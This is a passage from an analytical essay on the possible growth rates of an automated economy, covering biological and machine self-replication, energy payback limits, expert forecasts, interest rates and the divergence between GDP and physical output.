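| *Synechococcus elongatus* UTEX 2973, a cyanobacterium | 1.9 hours | Constant light, 3% carbon dioxide, 41°C |
| *Picochlorum celeri*, a marine microalga | About 2 hours | Strong light, warm seawater |
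| Fruit fly | About 1 day (calculated, not measured) | 29°C, every egg survives |
| House fly | 3.7 to 5.9 days | Flies from five dairies in Saudi Arabia |
| Norway rat | 46 days | Estimated maximum rate |

The *E. coli* figure comes from *Fast-Growing Engineered Microbes* and the *Vibrio* record from *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering*. The record depends on a broth made from animal brains and hearts. According to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, researchers have seen such speeds mainly in rich broths like this, and only for short periods.

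Cyanobacteria and microalgae are a better comparison for an economy, because they build themselves from light, carbon dioxide, water and minerals. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reports a doubling time of 1.9 hours for a cyanobacterium grown with about 70 times as much carbon dioxide as in ordinary air. *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth* reports a doubling time of two hours for a microalga.

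Neither organism could keep that up in a pond, where the cells soon shade one another. Outdoors, *Picochlorum celeri* produced an average of 31 grams per square meter a day over four months, according to *Cas9 deletion of lutein biosynthesis in the marine alga Picochlorum celeri*. At that rate, a pond holding 100 grams per square meter would take about three days to add another 100.

The fruit fly figure is a rough calculation by Forethought. Eggs become adults in seven days and a female lays up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become 202 flies in eight days. House fly populations grow several times more slowly, according to measurements in *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table*. House flies are a different species, but this suggests that "days" is a safer summary than "one day". For rats, a table in *Population Growth and Regulation* gives a maximum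 growth rate of 1.5% a day, which matches Forethought's doubling time of about six weeks.

### Why small things copy themselves faster

A cell takes in nutrients through its surface and has to supply its whole volume. Halving its width cuts the surface to a quarter and the volume to an eighth, so each gram has twice as much surface to feed it. *Chromosome-scale assembly of the streamlined picoeukaryote Picochlorum sp. SENEW3 genome* gives this as one reason that algae one to three thousandths of a millimeter wide take up nutrients efficiently.

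Small machines would also have less distance to cover. Suppose an engineer halves every dimension of a robot arm but keeps its hand moving at the same speed. Each movement is half as long, so the arm makes twice as many per hour. The arm and each part it places have an eighth of their former mass, so the arm handles its own weight in parts in half the time.

By that reasoning, copying time should rise in proportion to length, or to the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposals, and found that it rises with the fourth root:

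replication time = 1.78 × 10^7 seconds × M^(1/4)

where M is mass in kilograms. A replicator with 10,000 times the mass takes ten times as long. The formula gives 53 minutes for a bacterium, about seven months for a one-kilogram replicator and ten years for one of 100 tons. Freitas and Merkle caution that nobody has established whether the biological law applies to machines.

They use the trend to explain why no company sells self-replicating factories. A factory or machine shop would need 20 doublings to grow a millionfold, which they estimate would take 2 to 20 years in total. The owner would have to pay skilled operators throughout and might end up with an obsolete plant. Artificial labor would remove most of the operators' wages, but not the risk of obsolescence.

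### From flies and rats to factories

Forethought uses the biological figures to estimate how fast robots and other machines could eventually multiply. It sets bacteria aside because they may be too simple to build up to complex machines. Fruit flies at least have brains and respond to what they sense, and rats are a more conservative comparison. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable lower limit on machine doubling times.

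Robots would have to become much cheaper to get there from a first doubling time of about a year. Forethought estimates that the cost of a robot halves with every one to five doublings of production. It also estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10^14 robots at 100 watts each. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so reaching that number would take about 30 doublings. Over those 30 doublings, the doubling time would fall 64-fold, to about six days, if costs halved every five doublings, and to about nine hours if they halved every three.

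If they halved with every doubling, the robots would double in a small fraction of a second, which is absurd. Extrapolating cost trends this far requires a separate check on what is physically possible. Forethought also warns that another kind of equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

The biological comparison has a similar weakness. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made. A rat population that doubles in 46 days needs twice as much grain 46 days later, and the farms that grow it don't double that fast. An automated economy would have to expand the production of its inputs along with the machines that use them. This objection mostly doesn't apply to algae, which need very little that is ready-made.

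But algae, like other organisms, make little except more of themselves. A robot economy has to make furnaces, ships and chip factories as well as more robots. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, hold up large stable structures or move energy over long distances.

Forethought uses the organisms as proof of what is possible, not as a design to copy. It suggests that small machines could multiply first and then switch to building larger equipment, following either built-in rules or instructions from AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that engineers can build infrastructure that is a large disadvantage in the short term but later allows faster copying, whereas evolution can't.

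That is a good reason not to treat biological doubling speeds as an upper limit, but it doesn't make them a forecast. Flies show that a system with a brain and moving parts can double in days. Their speed depends on small size and ready-made food, and a power station has neither, so flies don't show that a system able to build one could double that fast.

### Machines designed to copy themselves

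Von Neumann, the mathematician behind the maximum growth rate, was also the first to study machine reproduction seriously. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his two main designs. In the informal one, a machine floats in a sea of spare parts. It follows a memory tape that specifies which part to pick up next and where to attach it, until it has built a copy of itself.

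Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its tape twice. It follows the tape to build the new body, then copies the tape into that body without interpreting it. This avoids the infinite regress that skeptics had raised as an objection, in which the machine's description of itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on.

The other design is a mathematical grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbors. Von Neumann proved that a pattern on this grid could build a copy of itself, which shows that self-replication is logically possible. But neither design includes the work of turning ore into parts.

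In 1980 a summer study for NASA proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where robots would pave a site, put up a canopy of solar cells and unpack the equipment into a disk 120 meters across. The factory would then make its own weight in new equipment from lunar soil every working year. The study counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because the lunar night lasts two weeks.

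How fast the factories multiply depends on how they share the work. If each one builds its own copy, there are 512 after ten working years. If the same factories all work on one copy at a time, each new factory starts contributing sooner, and there are 12,367. Working together this way amounts to continuous growth of 100% a year, so the number of factories doubles in about eight working months instead of twelve.

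Even the slower schedule is about five times faster in calendar time than Freitas and Merkle's formula implies for 100 tons. Nobody has built such a factory, so its speed is still only its designers' estimate.

Machines that copy part of themselves have existed for decades. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a $38 million plant that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in 1981, where robots made other robots, supervised by about 100 people. Fanuc expected $70 million of output in the first year, nearly twice what the plant cost. But that figure includes the value of any metal and parts that Fanuc bought from others, so we can't calculate a doubling time from it.

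RepRap, an open-source project, set out to design a 3D printer that could print its own parts. RepRap's *Doubling time* discusses a model that takes roughly nine hours to print each tray of parts, which someone then has to assemble. The printer can't make its own electronics. According to Hackaday's *Machines that build other machines* (2016), a decade of work had not produced a machine that could truly build itself, and buying a printer was usually cheaper than making one.

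A machine can copy itself quickly if the parts it is given are complex enough. Freitas and Merkle note that a simple Lego robot, which researchers have demonstrated, copies itself unusually fast for its size. In an extreme case that the NASA team considered, a robot only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished copy of itself. A doubling time therefore means little without a list of what the machine gets from outside.

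No one has yet measured a doubling time for robots that build robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) includes this feedback in its model of humanoid numbers, but treats it as a hypothetical process whose strength is "presently unmeasured".

### Closure and the last few percent

A system's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a strict standard for 100% closure, which requires a factory to make all its own components and every tool needed to make them. Freitas and Gilbreath also require the factory to supply its own energy and control, and to make enough of each part fast enough.

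Filling one gap tends to open others. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a machine that can, and that machine has parts of its own. Suppose each part on the list requires, on average, m new kinds of part. The full list is then longer than the original by a factor of

1 + m + m² + ... = 1 / (1 − m)

The list doubles in length when m is 0.5, becomes ten times as long when m is 0.9, and never ends when m is 1 or more. A finite list exists, because the world economy already makes all its own machines, but Freitas and Gilbreath report that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

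Rare materials create another difficulty. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of equipment, using three different lists of ingredients:

| Ingredients | Chemical elements | Soil needed for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

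All three pass 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The remaining tenth takes much more soil because it includes elements that are scarce on the Moon. On Earth, geology has already concentrated many of these elements into ores, so the last tenth should require less extra material, but designing machines around common elements would still help.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that some products could reach 90% to 96% closure. The rest would be "vitamin parts", such as electronics, bearings and precision instruments, which are light enough to ship from Earth. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a newer lunar design that keeps its imported processors and precision instruments in a central hub.

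Vitamin parts can support a lot of growth at first. If they make up 2% of a machine's weight, each ton of imports is enough for 50 tons of machines. But once outside suppliers are working at full capacity, the number of machines can grow only as fast as the suppliers' output. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) makes this point about space settlements, where surplus steel can't replace missing motors or electronics. An economy that included its own chip factories would have full closure, but it would have to expand those factories as fast as everything else.

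### A machine shop in a box

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, Carl Feynman proposes an "Autofac" that relies on vitamin parts, which are components it cannot make itself. The Autofac is a 50-kilogram metal shed, one meter on each side, containing robot arms and miniature machine tools run by AI software in a distant data center. The owner supplies 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and the Autofac turns them into another Autofac.

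Feynman estimates from the price and weight of machine tools that a machinist would need about a year to build a complete machine shop, and a professional machinist agreed. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of the usual size, so each movement takes a fifth of the time. It works around the clock, which makes it four times faster again, but Feynman doubles the result because robots are clumsier than people:

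1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

Ten doublings a year would turn one Autofac into about a thousand after a year and a billion after three. Freitas and Merkle's formula gives a doubling time of a year and a half for a 50-kilogram replicator, about 15 times as long as the Autofac's, though replication is easier for the Autofac than for an organism that makes everything itself.

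By weight, an Autofac's supplies would be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. Most of the objections from commenters were about that last 2%. An Autofac can't make its own chips or camera sensors, and a billion Autofacs would need a million tons of these other supplies. One commenter thought the design was technically feasible but not competitive with ordinary factories, which use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper than steel ones.

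Feynman had better answers on tools and precision. A machine shop can soften a worn steel cutting tool, sharpen it and harden it again, and machinists learned before 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones. But robots would also have to handle the small problems that now need people. Another commenter had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to fully automate its machining. Its machines often ran unattended for six hours or more, but people still had to do the remaining jobs.

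A small cell feeds itself easily because it has a lot of surface for its volume, but the same ratio would make a tiny steel furnace lose heat too fast to stay hot. Feynman guesses that a steel mill needs at least a cubic meter of molten metal, enough for about 100 Autofacs. At three kilowatts each, a billion Autofacs would use nearly as much electricity as the whole world does now.

### Energy payback as a ceiling on growth

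An energy system's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if every panel's output went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most 10% a day. In general,

growth ≤ 1 / payback time

and the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.69 times the payback time. The same rule applies to any product needed for its own production, such as the steel in a steel mill.

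The fourth part of Binder's series calculates these payback times from the 2017 US accounts. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work, plants run at emergency levels of use, and nobody builds offices or other facilities for people.

| Sector | Payback with today's energy mix | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
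| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

Each payback time counts only the sector's own product, so the whole economy grows more slowly than any of these ceilings. With today's energy mix, the lowest ceiling is 9 a year, for oil and gas, far above the 1.15 the economy could achieve. With solar power, the ceiling for electricity is 0.64, not much higher than the economy's 0.48, and energy becomes the main limit on growth.

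### A solar grid built to last one year

Most of the material in a modern solar panel protects it outdoors for decades. Since a fast-growing economy would favor short-lived equipment, Binder designed a system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter and contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Aluminum lines carry the power, and batteries made mostly of iron ore store some of it for the night.

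Building a system that sends power 1,000 kilometers takes 0.90 megajoules per watt of steady output, assuming materials take as much energy to produce as they do today. One watt is one joule a second, so the system generates the energy used to build it in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. The panels account for only 1.8 of those days, the batteries for two, and the cables, converters and transmission lines for the other 6.6.

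Materials also take a minimum amount of energy to make, however good the technology. At that thermodynamic limit, payback would fall to 3.4 days. Engineers probably can't get very close to it, since the best iron and aluminum plants still use up to about twice the minimum after decades of effort.

The 10.4 days leave out the energy that goes into building factories. As in Forethought's correction for robot factories, that cost weighs more heavily the faster the economy grows, so Binder adds a term that rises with growth:

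growth = 1 / (T + B × growth)

Here T is the payback time without factories. To find B, he multiplies each process's share of T by the time its plant takes to handle as much energy as went into building it, then adds the results. For example, an aluminum smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminum it makes each year embodies 62 terajoules, so it handles its own building energy in about 16 days. Smelting accounts for three days of T, so it adds about 46 to B, which totals 154. With T at 10.4 days, the equation gives growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

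Delays in processing materials and building factories add a few more days:

| Design | Energy payback | Shortest doubling time with factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

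Even if materials spent twelve days in transit at every step, the doubling time would be about a month or less. Binder also tested the 1,000-kilometer design with storage, assuming factories as expensive as today's, and got a doubling time of 32 days before adding delays. The result therefore depends more on making the grid light and short-lived than on building better factories.

### Missing parts and missing industries

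Several components are still unproven. The panel needs two stacked layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Such cells have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them at large commercial scale. Binder assumes a finished panel could reach up to 25% efficiency and last a year outdoors. Researchers have tested the preferred catalyst for the battery for only hundreds of hours, although simpler catalysts would still give the battery about 50% efficiency, down from 55%.

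The estimates for the factories are even less certain. Claude Opus 4.8 sized the lightest plant for each of 36 processes and estimated how long each would take to build, usually two to three weeks. Some raw materials would also run short early. A system that started at today's world power use, about 18 terawatts, and doubled every 16 days would reach 100 terawatts in about six weeks. At that size, its panels would need more cesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, but the panels would probably need a new formula without cesium.

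Binder thinks much smaller machines could double faster only if they used power where they collected it. Machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and cables, so they would still take weeks to double. Without batteries and cables, panel thickness would limit how fast they double, and he can't rule out energy production that doubles every several days.

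None of these figures is a growth rate for the whole economy. If energy were free and everything else stayed as in the 2017 tables, the economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. For the economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign machine tools, vehicles, robots and chip factories as drastically as the power grid. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but he thinks complex machinery could be a tighter limit than energy. Machinery has longer supply chains, and no simple physical calculation shows how short they could become.

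## Forecasts, interest rates and the difference between physical output and GDP

Calculating how fast an automated economy could grow doesn't show how likely that growth is. Economists and forecasters have published estimates, and interest rates give some idea of what investors expect. Many of the estimates that seem to conflict aren't directly comparable, because some are based on the assumption that machines will be able to do all human work and others aren't.

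### What forecasters expect

In 2021 Davidson judged it "plausible but far from certain" that world output would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. A colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated that AI had about a 50% chance of raising world growth to 20% to 30% a year by 2050, and about an 80% chance by 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss estimates that high, and concluded that it didn't.

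The economists in the best survey he could find were far more skeptical. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the 20th century and did not mention AI. Average growth could also stay below 5% despite a late burst, since 75 years of 2% growth followed by five years of 30% growth average only 3.6%.

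Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. If the chance of developing such AI were 60%, and explosive growth were impossible without it, the overall odds would be about 30%. Trammell's forecast in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* is also conditional. He thinks it much more likely than not that advanced enough AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year, the fastest pace that East Asian countries have sustained. He considers radically faster growth plausible but sees no grounds for confidence in it.

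Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed recent survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Participants forecast average US GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, both unconditionally and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

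In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks without costing more than human work, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, and superforecasters gave it 13%.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2045–2049, everything considered | 2045–2049, after rapid AI progress | 80% range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
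| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Even the top of the AI experts' range is well below 30%, although a few individuals forecast growth far above 10%. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical of their professions.

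The rapid scenario comes close to full automation, but it covers most tasks rather than all of them, and it describes what AI can do, not what firms have adopted. Even in this scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. Some economists also expected growth to suffer if many people left the workforce, but their leaving would not hurt growth if machines could do everything they had done.

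Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth: electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centers take years to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

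The first two reasons are better arguments for a delay than for a permanent limit. In the construction-delay calculations described earlier, an automated economy still grew explosively even with long building times. Twenty years is also a long time for firms to put off using robots that could work in any factory as cheaply as people. A forecast of 3.5% for the late 2040s therefore makes sense only if adoption is very slow or the robots still can't do some essential work.

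### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

At the low end, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over ten years. According to Karger and colleagues, he counted the tasks that AI could affect and found that most were of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both.

In a calculation of this kind, the gain in output is roughly the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the cost saving. If AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that made up 5% of output, total output would rise by about 0.75%. The result is small because both numbers are small, and both would increase if AI improved.

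Binder objects to a Nobel laureate's estimate, apparently Acemoglu's, that AI will add about 1% to GDP over a decade, because it essentially assumes that AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level throughout. That is a serious fault in a forecast for the 2030s, though the estimate may still be about right for the tools it covers. It can't be compared with the results for full automation, because it leaves out machines that could build more workers.

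### Interest rates as a test

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. Borrowers would have to offer them more, so long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using these rates to find out whether investors expect explosive growth. It starts from Ramsey's rule, r = ρ + ηg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is expected growth, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and η is 1, expected growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, and expected growth of 30% implies 31%.

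Fear that AI will cause human extinction should also raise interest rates, because it too discourages saving. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them.

In the data that Chow and colleagues collected on inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real interest rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample that includes many developing countries, the rate was only 0.2 points higher. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and it was not close to 30% in any of these countries.

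Real rates have risen sharply but are still far below the levels that explosive growth would imply. The US government's ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, up 1.06 percentage points in a year (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year yield was about 2.95% in late September (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). With the same values of η and ρ, 2.95% implies expected growth of just under 2% a year.

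Much of the recent rise in bond yields probably has little to do with growth. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, attributes it largely to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The bank ING estimates that AI accounts for about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields, and that 70% of this effect comes from hopes of higher productivity (*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, The News International, 2026). If the same proportions applied to the ten-year real yield, those hopes would have added about 0.15 percentage points to it in the past year.

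Interest rates can also be high for reasons unrelated to technology. The think tank Brookings puts the underlying real rate in advanced economies at more than 7% in the early 1980s, when nobody expected explosive growth. It attributes the long decline since then partly to aging populations saving more for retirement.

### What low rates can rule out

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a whole don't confidently expect explosive growth, but there could still be a substantial chance of it. A bond's price depends on how much its payment would be worth to people in each possible future. If everyone became enormously rich, the payment would be worth very little to them, so the price depends mostly on the futures where growth stays normal.

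Suppose growth will be 2% a year for 20 years, after which it will either stay at 2% or rise to 30% for the following ten years. With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, the 30-year real rate would be:

| Chance of explosive growth after year 20 | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth raises the 30-year interest rate by only a third of a percentage point, which would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing. If the explosive growth were expected sooner, the rise would be barely larger, because a 10% chance can't add more than 0.35 points to the 30-year rate even if explosive growth would make the bond worthless.

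The same arithmetic applies when investors disagree. When η is 1, the market rate depends on investors' average belief, weighted by wealth. If investors who owned a tenth of all wealth were certain of explosive growth and everyone else thought it impossible, the rate would again be 3.3%. The test is therefore weak at detecting beliefs that few investors hold, even if those investors are well informed.

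In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low interest rates meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. Investors who believed markets were wrong could bet against long-term bonds, but they might have to wait years for other investors to agree. They would also be betting against a Treasury market worth $32 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026).

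Halperin gave a more limited reading in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026). He took a 30-year rate of 2.75% as evidence against strong confidence in 30% growth within the next few decades, but thought an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect.

Changes in interest rates are also hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. By Ramsey's rule, this implies that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or become less worried about extinction. They may also have become less certain about future growth, which encourages saving and so lowers rates.

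Interest rates might stay low even if investors expected fast growth. Chow and colleagues note that new products could keep extra money valuable to people however rich they became, which would remove the reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that "economic growth" is not really one thing. This also complicates comparisons between GDP forecasts and calculations of physical output.

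### When goods double and GDP doesn't

Real GDP combines cars, haircuts and everything else into one number. Trammell explains that its growth rate is the average growth rate of all these quantities, weighted by each one's share of spending. Statisticians keep updating the weights, so a product that becomes very cheap may count for very little, even if factories make far more of it.

Suppose an economy makes only manufactured goods and live performances, and people start by spending half their money on each. Machines then double the output of goods every year, while the number of performances stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is one-half, people soon place little value on additional goods, and the price of goods falls sharply.

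| Year | Quantity of goods | Share of spending on goods | Real GDP | GDP growth that year | Output at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 11% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 | 3% | 16.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.1% | 513 |

By the fifth year, the price of goods relative to performances has fallen to about a thousandth of its starting level. The output of goods is still doubling every year, but GDP growth has fallen to 3%. At the original prices, the economy would appear to be 16.5 times its starting size instead of 1.94 times. Both figures are correct, but people are much less than 16 times better off, because the performances they now want more of are no more plentiful than before.

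If the elasticity were exactly one, goods would keep half of all spending and GDP would grow by 41% a year. If it were above one, their share would rise and GDP growth would approach 100% a year.

Trammell argues that even under full automation, with machines able to give the performances too, new products could slow GDP growth while the economy's ability to produce was accelerating. Suppose people came to spend 90% of their money on some new kind of entertainment whose supply grew by 2% a year, while the supply of everything else grew by 50%. GDP would grow by only 6.8%. We can't predict from growth theory what people will want to buy once they can have almost anything, so the effect on GDP is ambiguous. Still, Trammell doesn't consider this a very strong reason to expect slow growth.

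One reason to agree with him is that GDP includes new machines and factories, whereas his example assumes that people consume everything at once. If owners spent half of all income on new capital, and the quantity they bought grew by 50% a year, that alone would add 25 percentage points to GDP growth, whatever happened to the price of consumer goods. A large gap between physical output and GDP is therefore more likely later, once owners invest a smaller share of their income.

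Binder avoids the problem by not converting his results into GDP. He argues that physical output is the better measure of what is at stake, because military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on what it costs. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would make four times as many drones and shells as an otherwise equal rival, even if drones had become so cheap that they added little to GDP. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

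This is convincing for weapons, housing and energy, but less so for well-being in general, because people also value things that factories can't make. Measuring total physical output also requires a set of prices to weight different goods, such as tons of steel and kilowatt-hours. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, any weights give the same answer because every industry grows at the same rate, but the choice matters during the first few years, when machinery grows much faster than electricity.

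A forecast of slow GDP growth and a forecast of an industrial explosion could therefore both come true. Few of the economists surveyed seem to have had this in mind, since the main reasons they gave were slow adoption and shortages, which would also hold back physical output. However, some participants with the highest growth forecasts told the Forecasting Research Institute that US GDP might no longer be a relevant measure in a radically changed world.
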